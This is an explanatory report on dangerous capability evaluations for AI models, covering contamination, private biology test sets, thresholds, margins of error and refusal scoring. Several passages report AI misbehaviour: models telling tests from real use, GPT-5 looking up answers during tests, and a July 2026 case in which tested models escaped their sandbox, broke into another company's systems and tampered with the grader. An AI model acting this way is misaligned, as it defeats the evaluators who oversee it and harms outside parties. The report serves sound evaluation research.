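# Dangerous capability evaluations built from unpublished real-world material

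## What these evaluations measure and how contamination spoils them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most such tests concern biological and chemical weapons or attacks on computer systems. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. Some are sets of written questions with a marking key. Others give the model a computer and a target to break into, or compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who attempt it without. The results are useful only if the model worked out the answers instead of recalling them. A model trained on a large part of the web may have already seen published answers, so some evaluators build their tests from unpublished real-world material.

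*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". To apply this definition, an evaluator has to name the harm and the person attempting it, then ask which obstacle the model removes and which ones remain. For example, a person who learns about uranium enrichment from a model may still have no uranium and no centrifuge.

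### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company uses evaluation scores to make decisions about its models. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Nobody can measure that directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests as stand-ins and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score at which the model may have reached High. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores in a Capabilities Report, then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper evidence, such as a laboratory study. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the next level, "Critical", needs them while it is still in development. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

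Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Answering written questions about a failed laboratory procedure is much easier than guiding a beginner through it, so a model that cannot answer the questions probably cannot guide the beginner. A model that answers them well may still be unable to do so. CSIS cites two results that illustrate this gap. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work.

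A low score, though, may understate what a model can do, because testers may not have drawn out all of its abilities. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to do so as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Google DeepMind had argued from low scores that one of its models was incapable of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its overseers do not share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that those scores only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack the relevant skills in deployment.

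Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not exclude meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out a different threshold, the automation of AI research, was "becoming increasingly difficult". As models improve, evaluators no longer get reassuring low scores and have to determine whether the high scores reflect real capability.

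### Three routes to an unearned score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can diagnose faults in old tower clocks, and sets it fifty cases.

*Training contamination* means that a model's training data included the questions, the answers or close variants of them. Suppose the evaluator took the fifty cases from a repair manual, but a hobbyist had copied them onto a forum years earlier, with the answers, and the developer's web crawl collected the forum. The model trained on that crawl scores 48. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists common sources of contamination, including scraped copies of the test files, and blog posts or teaching materials that discuss the questions. Even a paraphrase or translation of the questions can contaminate the training data.

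*Solution contamination* happens when a model finds the answer during the test instead of working it out. For example, the evaluator may have written fresh cases, but a model with a web browser could find a cathedral newsletter that describes how the clockmaker fixed the same fault. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found instances of this when it searched its own test logs in 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles taken from past competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the solution online three times. CAISI also found that models had come across a Cybench answer without using the web, because someone had left it in a configuration file.

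The most extreme case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) notes that OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation found that the attack targeted the scoring system. Tampering with the scorer, which CAISI calls grader gaming, is a separate problem because the model gets the marks without the answer.

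*Tuning towards known questions* is something the developer does. The crude version is deliberate training contamination, where the developer trains the model on the test itself. In a subtler version, the developer has never seen any of the fifty clock cases but knows their format, and commissions two thousand practice cases in the same style. The model's score rises from 20 to 45. That score is accurate if the model can now diagnose clocks in general, but it overstates the model's ability if the model fails when someone describes the same fault in different terms. Angulo and colleagues point to models that do well on newly written mathematics problems but do worse when a researcher changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

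Unpublished material can prevent training contamination for as long as it stays unpublished. It only partly prevents solution contamination, because a model that can't find the answers on the web can still find any left in the test environment. It helps least of all against tuning, since a developer without the exact questions can still train on similar ones.

Angulo and colleagues divide the ground more finely, by what the leaked information is about, and their main claim is that keeping a test set private closes just one route of five. A private question written from a published case report is compromised from the day someone writes it, because the report itself may be in the training data. Unpublished sources therefore offer something that private questions alone do not. Extended to such sources, the scheme looks like this:

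| What reaches the model | Term | Private questions, published sources | Private questions, unpublished sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself | Direct | Closed | Closed |
| The document behind the question | Derivative | Open | Closed while the document stays private |
| The later event that settles the answer | Temporal | Open | Open if anyone publishes the result before the training cutoff |
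| The pattern such questions follow | Distributional | Open | Open |
| The answer, during the test | Acquired | Open | Web search closed; stray files and break-ins open |

### Errors in both directions

Contamination is best known for inflating scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured this effect by comparing how models did on the original wording of a question and on a paraphrase. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrase, after correction for the same gap in a clean model. In a dangerous capability evaluation, 19 points could push a harmless model over an indicative threshold. This false alarm would harm people such as biologists, whose legitimate questions the new safeguards would block.

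Contamination can also hide a real change. Suppose the old clock model had memorised most of the answers and scored 44, while its successor has memorised none, can actually diagnose clocks, and scores 45. The evaluator sees a one-point gain, although the ability to diagnose clocks has improved greatly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the general effect, in which apparent progress on a test does not match progress in the skill. It adds that easy questions are more likely to leak, so most of the remaining signal comes from the hardest items.

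Xiao and Cheng's main finding is that contamination barely affected how models ranked against each other. Across 47 public models and four general benchmarks, the ranking by original questions and the ranking by paraphrases were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. Contamination had raised every model's score by roughly the same amount. But the models were of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, and the tests covered subjects like school mathematics and general knowledge. Stable rankings also don't help a company that decides on release by comparing one model's score with a fixed threshold, because uniform inflation distorts the absolute score.

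Doubts about contamination can also lead people to dismiss a true warning. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, argues that contamination "can rarely be ruled out", and that this weakens the inference from score to capability. The argument is fair, but anyone who would rather not act on an alarming result can also use it. A clean check does not fully answer it, since each detection method covers only some kinds of leak. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a finding limited by the method used and the access available. Evaluators have a stronger answer if they can show that the material was never public.

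### What the unpublished material is, and why it stays secret

These evaluations repeatedly draw on four kinds of material. Laboratory records and the people who keep them provide tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists gain by doing the work and seldom write down. Unreleased experimental data provide questions whose answers have been measured but not published. Malware collections and private code let evaluators test hacking skill on programs absent from public repositories. Restricted government records matter most for nuclear weapons, whose development, according to OpenAI, "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

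Much of this material is an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom formalised in 2011 for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The standard example is instructions for building a thermonuclear weapon, which are hazardous because they are correct. A good dangerous capability test carries the same kind of risk on a smaller scale, because its answer key has to be right and, for some questions, the right answer is just what a malicious reader lacks. Developers keep an ordinary benchmark private only to protect the score, and they can publish it once it has served its purpose. A hazardous test has to stay private to protect the public as well, and that need has no natural end.

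### The precedent of CASP

Every two years since 1994, structural biologists have run a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), that uses unpublished protein structures to test programs that predict a protein's shape from its sequence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Reading the sequence of the chain is easy, but determining the shape by experiment is slow, so many groups write programs to predict it.

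Laboratories that are about to solve a structure tell the organisers, who release only the sequence. Teams submit their predicted shapes. The laboratory then provides the experimental result, and independent assessors, who may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, compare it with the predictions. The 2024 round drew more than 120,000 predictions on over 150 targets. For the 2026 round, CASP (2026) set 31 July as the last date for releasing targets and the end of August as the deadline for modelling. Until then, the laboratories had to keep their data out of papers, preprints, databases and conference materials.

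The blind design has made both good and bad results hard to dismiss. In 2020, deep-learning programs, above all AlphaFold2, came close to experimental accuracy, and leaked answers could not explain their success. In the 2024 round, deep-learning methods usually did no better than older ones at predicting RNA and DNA structures, despite claims that deep learning had solved that problem too.

CASP can do this because its ground truth comes from an experiment that is independent of the predictors. A hazard test has ground truth for narrow questions, such as which step of a procedure failed or whether a piece of code contains a flaw. But it has no ground truth for the underlying question of whether the model would help a real person do harm, because nobody can responsibly run that experiment.

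CASP also has the advantage that its answers need to stay secret for only a few months, after which the organisers publish all the predictions and scores, though a laboratory may keep its own data confidential for longer. The answers to a hazard test may never be safe to release, so they have to stay secret indefinitely, and outsiders may never be able to check the scoring. CASP also uses new questions every round, and laboratories have supplied 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds. Hazardous material is scarcer and fewer people are allowed to handle it, so it is tempting to reuse the same questions on one model after another. Each reuse creates another chance of exposure.

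Unpublished material can still be familiar. In CASP, a new protein may closely resemble one whose structure has been public for years, and a program can then do well by copying the known structure. For the 2026 round, CASP therefore asked in several categories for targets without such relatives. As a rule of thumb, it told laboratories that a target is probably not hard enough if AlphaFold3, a successor to AlphaFold2, already models its structure well. A secret laboratory protocol that differs from a published one in only two steps has the same weakness as a test.

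An evaluator who calls a test "contamination-proof" therefore has to check that claim for the questions, for the documents behind them and, if the model has tools, again for every run. Few published evaluations give readers enough information to check it themselves. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 38 company reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Only 5% fully reported their controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five routes of contamination. The disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an entry, which is often the truthful answer when the evaluator cannot inspect the model's training data.

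## Writing questions from unpublished laboratory practice

Written methods leave out much of what makes an experiment work. A protocol, or set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, may say to spin a blood sample in a centrifuge and draw off one layer of cells. An experienced technician knows to switch off the centrifuge's brake first, because a sudden stop mixes the layers again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of safety tests published with that model, gives the company's working hypothesis that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge of this kind, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. If so, a model that could supply this knowledge would make that obstacle easier to overcome.

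Tacit knowledge is also useful to an evaluator who worries about contamination. If people seldom write it down, web crawls will collect little of it. But turning it into a test requires writing it down, and the evaluator then has to keep that text private.

### How OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes one method for writing such questions. The company asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to transcribe protocols they had personally used, with precise steps, equipment and reagents. Scientists who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to significantly alter several steps. The scientists then wrote three questions on each protocol. Each question introduces a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the protocol and describes the failed result. The model has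 to identify the mistake and correct it in a short written answer. After independent experts reviewed the items, 52 protocols and 156 questions remained.

The protocols themselves were not online, so the test avoids the weakness of private questions written from published sources. The short-answer format also removes the help a model gets from a list of options.

The correct answers are less firmly established than in CASP, where a laboratory measures them. The question's author knows which mistake they introduced, but OpenAI does not report that anyone ran the faulty version of the experiment. The marking key therefore depends on an expert's account of what would go wrong and reviewers' agreement with it. A failed experiment often has several plausible causes, so a model could give a sensible diagnosis that does not match the key.

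For the human baseline, 12 other PhD experts answered questions from the set. OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. With 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score, and a different group could have moved it several points in either direction. OpenAI's system cards also don't report how the company divided the questions among the experts or whether they could look things up. Both choices affect the threshold. A protein engineer will score lower on virology questions than a virologist, and lower expert scores make the threshold easier for a model to reach.

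### Tests built from other material

ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which OpenAI runs alongside TroubleshootingBench, starts from published protocols. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, wrote the original multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions. Each gives a common protocol with a gross error added, describes the result and asks for the fix. A model with a browser could look up the correct version, so OpenAI blocks certain websites, uses a classifier to flag cheating in the browsing records, and reviews every flagged record by hand.

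Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience set the human baseline for ProtocolQA. Their median score was 42%. Their consensus score, which takes the most common answer to each question as the group's answer, was 54%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) labels the same 54% figure the 80th percentile of the individual experts, without explaining the change.

The smallest of the four sets has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published it. Some answers can be found only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, and others are known only to people who have tried the protocol themselves. The threshold is the experts' consensus score of 80%, well above the 80th percentile score of 63% for individual PhD experts. OpenAI also scores models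 on this set by consensus, taking the most common answer over 32 attempts, so their scores are comparable to the threshold.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety. According to SecureBio, the test covers practical dual-use methods, which can serve both legitimate research and misuse, and excludes overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 16 combinations of true and false, and ten allow 1,024, so random guesses are rarely correct.

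Human experts also find these questions hard. The post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, while OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. In December 2025, OpenAI compared its models with that average. By mid-2026 it was using a stricter threshold of 31%, its estimate of the 80th-percentile score among the 36 experts who took the test.

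The number of VCT questions varies between documents. The card for GPT-5.2 describes "350 fully held-out virology troubleshooting questions", and OpenAI still gave that number in August 2026. SecureBio put the VCT at 322 questions when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and OpenAI changed to 322 in September. Neither organisation explains the difference. OpenAI may have used an older, longer version and later dropped 28 questions, or it may have kept printing an outdated number. If it did drop 28, a model that scored 50% on the longer version could score from 46% to 54% on the shorter one, depending on which questions it dropped.

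OpenAI runs these "fully held-out" questions itself, so they are held out from its training data but not from the company. Readers have to rely on OpenAI to have kept the questions out of that data.

SecureBio has written three more question sets of this kind. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that an expert panel considered essential to any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on pathogens that a panel considered especially open to misuse. World Class Biology has 96 open-ended questions about topics that only a handful of specialists know. Markers check each answer against a list of points it must contain and points it must not.

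SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model, OpenAI's flagship in summer 2026, outscored every human expert on all four sets. But the experts often answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores are erratic. In the earlier test of GPT-5.5, the one person who beat the model on World Class Biology had answered two questions.

### How precise a score can be

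Suppose a model scores exactly 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. If the 156 questions are a sample of all the questions that scientists could have written in this way, the standard formula gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.364 × 0.636 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.075

The margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the model's score on the wider pool of questions could plausibly be from 29% to 44%. This calculation assumes that each question is marked right or wrong on a single attempt. Averaging over several attempts, as OpenAI does, would narrow the margin somewhat.

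The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but each protocol has three questions. A model may well get all three right if it understands the protocol, or all three wrong if it misunderstands it. If the three results always matched, the test would have only 52 independent items. Replacing 156 with 52 in the formula gives a margin of about 13 points, or a range of 23% to 49%. The true margin is presumably between this and the original one. If the results within a protocol had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about 9.5 points.

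GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two models that OpenAI added to the GPT-6 series in September 2026, scored 38.6%, which is 2.2 points above the threshold. That difference amounts to three or four questions and is much smaller than any of these margins. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. The range around its score lies above the threshold if the questions are independent (41% to 56%), but includes the threshold if the model gets them right or wrong in groups of three (35% to 62%). The threshold is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 people.

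Comparisons between two models can be more precise, because both answer the same questions and a hard question is hard for both. For example, if one model answers 62 of the 156 questions correctly and another answers 75, the gap is 8.3 points. If each had taken a separate test, the margin of error on that gap would be 11 points and the gap could be chance. But on the same test, the second model might succeed where the first failed on 22 questions, with the reverse on nine and matching results on the other 125. Only the 31 disagreements help show which model is better. The margin then falls to about 7 points, again if the questions are independent, and the gap looks real. This calculation needs the results for each question, but OpenAI's system cards give only the totals.

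OpenAI computes its own confidence intervals by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each problem, and warns that this captures the randomness between attempts but not all of the variation between problems. It says the method can produce "overly tight confidence intervals" for very small sets, especially when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a problem. If a model got the same 75 of 156 questions right on every attempt, its interval would have zero width, even though it might score quite differently on a new set of 156.

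SecureBio's figures show the same effect. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the VCT, based on at least ten runs. A margin that small can only describe how much the score varies when the same model repeats the same test. The margin is about 5.5 points when a score from 322 questions is used to estimate how the model would do on other questions of the same type.

### The 2026 scores and the effect of refusals

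OpenAI published these results for the GPT-6 series in September 2026. It gave two scores for Astra, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes. It gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna one score each.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra, refusals wrong | Astra, refusals right | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |
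| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Gryphon set | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| SecureBio virology | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |

A test of dangerous knowledge consists largely of biology questions that developers train their models to decline. Astra's two scores on the Gryphon set correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, which is far below the threshold, and 54, which is well above it.

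OpenAI describes the higher figure as a conservative upper bound. This is reasonable for safety decisions, since someone may later find a way around the refusals. But the figure is a poor measure of progress, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of its reported scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability.

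SecureBio leaves out refused questions and scores the rest. That method would give Astra about 57% on TroubleshootingBench, between OpenAI's figures of 48% and 63%. It can also skew scores, because the questions a model answers may be easier or harder than the ones it refuses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 by this measure on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, although it refused more than 90% of the questions. GPT-5.5 refused nothing on the VCT, so this problem does not affect its score there.

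Evaluators can also test a model with less refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 for approved life-science organisations, which OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 53.3% on TroubleshootingBench, against 44.1% for GPT-5.5. Some of that gain may come from knowledge that refusals had hidden, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also received extra life-science training, and these scores don't show how much each contributed.

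Small differences in method make it risky to compare scores from different system cards. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it described the model's 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench as lower than GPT-5.5's score, although it had listed GPT-5.5 at 44.1% a few weeks earlier. Treating refusals differently would explain the discrepancy, and so would comparing Sol with GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs with a larger computing budget and scored 49.6%. OpenAI does not say which explanation applies.

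The company suspects that TroubleshootingBench and the Gryphon set are close to saturation and is considering retiring both. Its best general model gets only about half the marks on TroubleshootingBench, but scores have stopped rising clearly, with Astra at 48.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.0%. The test no longer separates the leading models well, perhaps because the remaining questions have disputable answers or because Astra's refusals hide an improvement.

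SecureBio's own tests of Astra had mixed results. OpenAI's card reports that Astra scored 57.8% on the VCT and 57.7% on a second version of it, the highest scores SecureBio had seen on either. Astra roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (65.9% against 66.5%) and did worse than it on World Class Biology (61.6% against 67.6%).

### Labwork Bench

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Labwork Bench, another test based on private laboratory material. In it, a model must connect changes in scientists' real protocols with their effect on the result. Some tasks involve finding a fault, and others improving a procedure that already works. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%.

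OpenAI classifies this test under beneficial capabilities, so it has no risk threshold. But it measures much the same skill that counts as a warning sign in TroubleshootingBench. Knowing why an experiment failed is useful to almost anyone who does experiments.

Proprietary data can still be contaminated, because its owner may have published parts of it, and a company can train a model on data it owns or licenses. The card nevertheless describes the test data as "proprietary and thus uncontaminated". GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had additional life-science training, and the card does not specify whether any of that material resembled the test. If it did, part of the 7.4-point gain could come from practice with the format.

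The card also doesn't give the number of questions or a human baseline. A gap of 7.4 points between models on separate tests would be within the margin of error for 156 independent questions (11 points) but well outside it for 1,000 (about 4 points).

### Whether an altered protocol is still familiar

The rule that scientists must alter several steps prevents the simplest kind of recall, where a model has the exact protocol in its training data. But it cannot make the protocol unfamiliar, because laboratories copy methods from one another, suppliers print them in product instructions, and a large model's training data probably includes many versions of any common technique. For example, published instructions for separating blood cells often include the advice about the centrifuge brake, so a question about the brake would test recall even if the rest of the protocol were unpublished.

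OpenAI has not described a check for TroubleshootingBench like CASP's request for proteins without close known relatives. Its cards do not say how many protocols came from publications, or give any measure of how much the altered ones differ from the originals.

The scores offer some evidence that models do not rely mainly on recalling published protocols. Models compare worst with experts on ProtocolQA, where the protocols are public and recall should help most. Astra is 13 points below the threshold on the published protocols and 12 points above it on the unpublished ones, even with its refusals counted as failures. The evidence is weak because different experts set the two baselines and the planted errors differ in kind.

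Familiarity with a technique also doesn't necessarily make a model's score unearned. Someone seeking help with a dangerous procedure would probably bring a variant of a published method, and a model that can apply general knowledge to the variant would be giving real help. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the questions are "uncontaminated" more than it weakens the case for treating a high score as a warning.

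The answers to the Gryphon questions are meant to be out of reach of anyone without laboratory experience or contacts, yet GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which has no laboratory experience, scored 81%. Either some of this knowledge is on record, or models can infer it, or they can make an educated guess from the four answer options. In each case, the knowledge in the questions is less tacit than intended.

### From answering questions to doing laboratory work

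The expert who writes a question has already done part of the troubleshooting by noticing that the experiment failed, deciding which details matter and describing them. A novice looking at a cloudy tube may not know that it should be clear. The novice also has to carry out the model's correction by hand, and may make a new mistake. The images in the VCT reduce the first problem a little, but none of the question sets tests whether a person can act on the answer.

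OpenAI accepts much of this. In the GPT-5.2 card, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that its models could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was applying the High safeguards anyway. In the GPT-5.6 card, it added that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". The null result of the laboratory trial that CSIS cites is a reason to take that possibility seriously. But the models in that trial were more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result is little evidence about their successors.

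Conversations with working scientists get closer to practice than fixed questions do. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, three of its biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning the model. In one exchange, a biologist described a set of samples and a research aim and asked for a plan. The model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study, and it correctly interpreted two figures from that study. It also misread a published paper and defended its reading until the biologist pointed out the mistake, an error that an expert would catch but a novice might miss.

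SecureBio concluded that the model is probably less useful to novices because it steers risky questions towards general concepts, though experienced people may still benefit from the high-level direction. After testing GPT-5.6, SecureBio judged that it could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but no novices take part in any of these question sets.

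## Using unpublished experimental data

An expert who writes a question also has to write its answer, so the question can't require knowledge the expert lacks. Experimental data remove that limit. Suppose a seed company makes 300 crosses between wheat varieties and weighs the harvest from each. Nobody at the company could have predicted how the crosses would rank, but the ranking can be read from the measured yields. An evaluator can give a model the parents of all 300 crosses and the yields of 200, then ask it to rank the other 100. Experts don't have to supply the answers, or agree on them as reviewers had to for TroubleshootingBench.

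Measurement error limits the score any model can achieve, because the ranking would change somewhat if the company grew the same crosses again. Suppose the yields from two seasons have a correlation of 0.81. Even a model that predicted the true quality of every cross perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.9 (the square root of 0.81) with one season's yields. A score of 0.7 is mediocre if the ceiling is 1 but very good if the ceiling is 0.75.

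### The RNA test

Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that relies heavily on AI, run two evaluations on unpublished experimental data. Anthropic uses them to assess models against CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, though neither test involves a weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

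Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the first test. The participant, human or model, receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score based on a laboratory measurement, but is not told what the score measures. RNA is a chain molecule built from four chemical units, whose order affects what the molecule does. The participant has to work out how sequence relates to score, predict the scores of a second set of sequences, and propose new sequences that should score as high as possible.

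Designing new sequences requires the participant to predict how sequences outside the data will perform. A statistical model fitted to known sequences is most reliable for similar ones, but those will seldom be much better than the originals. A sequence that differs more may be a real improvement, or it may only look like one because the statistical model's prediction is wrong.

Dyno has published neither the sequences nor the objective. Withholding the biological context adds some protection, since a participant who recognised the molecule could draw on papers about it. Anthropic gives each model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and samples eight attempts. Dyno then grades the results, so Anthropic can run the test without holding the answers.

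The prediction score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the sequences with the measured order. If there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of sequences, and d is the difference between a sequence's predicted and measured ranks. Suppose a model ranks five sequences 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 when the measured order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Four of them are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guesses average 0. Only the order counts, so a model could get every value wrong and still score 1 if it ranked the sequences correctly.

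The design score is the "ground-truth function" of the best sequence proposed. Anthropic does not explain how Dyno determines this for a new sequence. Dyno might make and measure each one, or estimate its function with a computer model fitted to a larger dataset. If Dyno estimates it, the design score would partly reflect agreement with that model, and the advantage of a measured answer would be smaller.

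Anthropic has since added two measures because the original ones no longer showed much difference between recent models. One is the rank correlation within the top 5% of sequences. A designer cares most about telling good sequences from excellent ones, but a model can do well overall by telling poor sequences from average ones. The other is the median score of all the designs a model proposes, which a single lucky sequence cannot raise.

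### Comparison with 57 people

Dyno has given the RNA task to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic describes them as coming from "the leading edge of the US ML-bio labor market" and calls them "candidates", which suggests that Dyno used the task in hiring. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic treats a model's result as notable if its average score beats the 75th percentile of these people, and sets a second, higher threshold at the best person's score.

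Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026), performed nearly as well as the best people. According to the summary of results on the web page *Dyno Therapeutics*, its average was above the 75th percentile for design and above the 90th for prediction. The top person beat that average on both.

Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, had average scores in the same two bands. Its designs typically scored higher than those of Mythos 5 and Opus 5, two models released in between, and its predictions were about as good as theirs. In one of its eight attempts, it predicted better than the top person and every earlier model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers" on this kind of task.

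That conclusion is somewhat generous. About 14 of the 57 people scored above the 75th percentile, so a good number of specialists could still be better than a system that beats that mark in design. The mark is also uncertain. If the 57 were a random sample of such specialists, the mark's percentile among all of them would have a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 57), or about 5.7 percentage points, and could plausibly be anywhere from the 64th to the 86th.

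The best of the model's eight attempts also isn't comparable with one attempt by one person. Someone using the model could run it eight times too, but without Dyno's answers they would need to do experiments to find out which attempt was best.

The human scores span eight years, during which the available software changed a great deal. Candidates in 2018 had no AI system to write code, but recent ones may have had help from a model much like those being tested. Anthropic does not break the scores down by year. Its charts also leave out individual attempts that fell below the human median, so readers cannot see how often a model did badly.

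Anthropic also tests whether models can learn from earlier attempts. It gives each model eight reports that Mythos Preview wrote on the RNA task, with their scores, and allows 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 improved on every measure except the overall prediction score. Mythos 5.1 improved on all of them, though its overall prediction scores varied more between attempts. Anthropic does not compare these results with the human scores because the reports show which methods worked on the same data, and the human participants had no such reports.

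### The capsid test

Dyno's second test concerns adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which cause no disease and are used in gene therapy to carry DNA into cells. Dyno supplies 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's protein shell, or capsid, and the model estimates the probability that each will assemble correctly. The model has no internet access and submits its answers only once, so it can't look anything up or use repeated submissions to work out the correct answers.

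The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen working shell received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Each model makes eight attempts under each of five conditions. In one, it has only its own knowledge. In another, it can use ESM-2, a public protein language model. Protein language models learn patterns from protein sequences, much as chatbots learn them from text. In the other three conditions, the model being tested must train its own protein language model on public sequences that Anthropic provides.

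Anthropic considers a result notable if a model working from its own knowledge beats a simple application of ESM-2. Mythos 5.1 did, with the highest score of any model tested in that condition. It also came first in one of the three training conditions and slightly behind Opus 5 in the other two. No people have taken this test, so the result shows only that the model can beat a public program used in a basic way. A specialist would probably adapt the program to the task first.

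### When a model matches an unpublished study

An unpublished study can also serve as an informal test. During SecureBio's open-ended conversations with GPT-5.5, a biologist got the model to propose much of an unpublished follow-up study. The model also interpreted two of the study's figures more completely than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had.

A single match of this kind is weak evidence of scientific insight, because the next step in a line of research is often fairly obvious. Suppose a model with real insight would match the study 80% of the time, and a model that knew only the field's usual next steps would match it 40% of the time. A match then doubles the odds that the model has insight, which raises the probability from 50% to 67% if the odds were even beforehand. Ten independent matches in ten attempts would multiply the odds by about 1,000.

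SecureBio reports this one match but does not say whether its biologists tried other unpublished studies and found no match. The biologist chose which samples to describe and how to state the aim, and those details may have pointed towards the experiments that followed. SecureBio also set no threshold for "largely" the same. A stronger test would use many studies, set the criteria in advance, and have judges compare the model's plans with other biologists' plans without knowing who wrote each one.

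A better-known match came in 2025 from Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. His group had spent years on the question and had an unpublished answer. Within two days, the system ranked the same answer first among its hypotheses.

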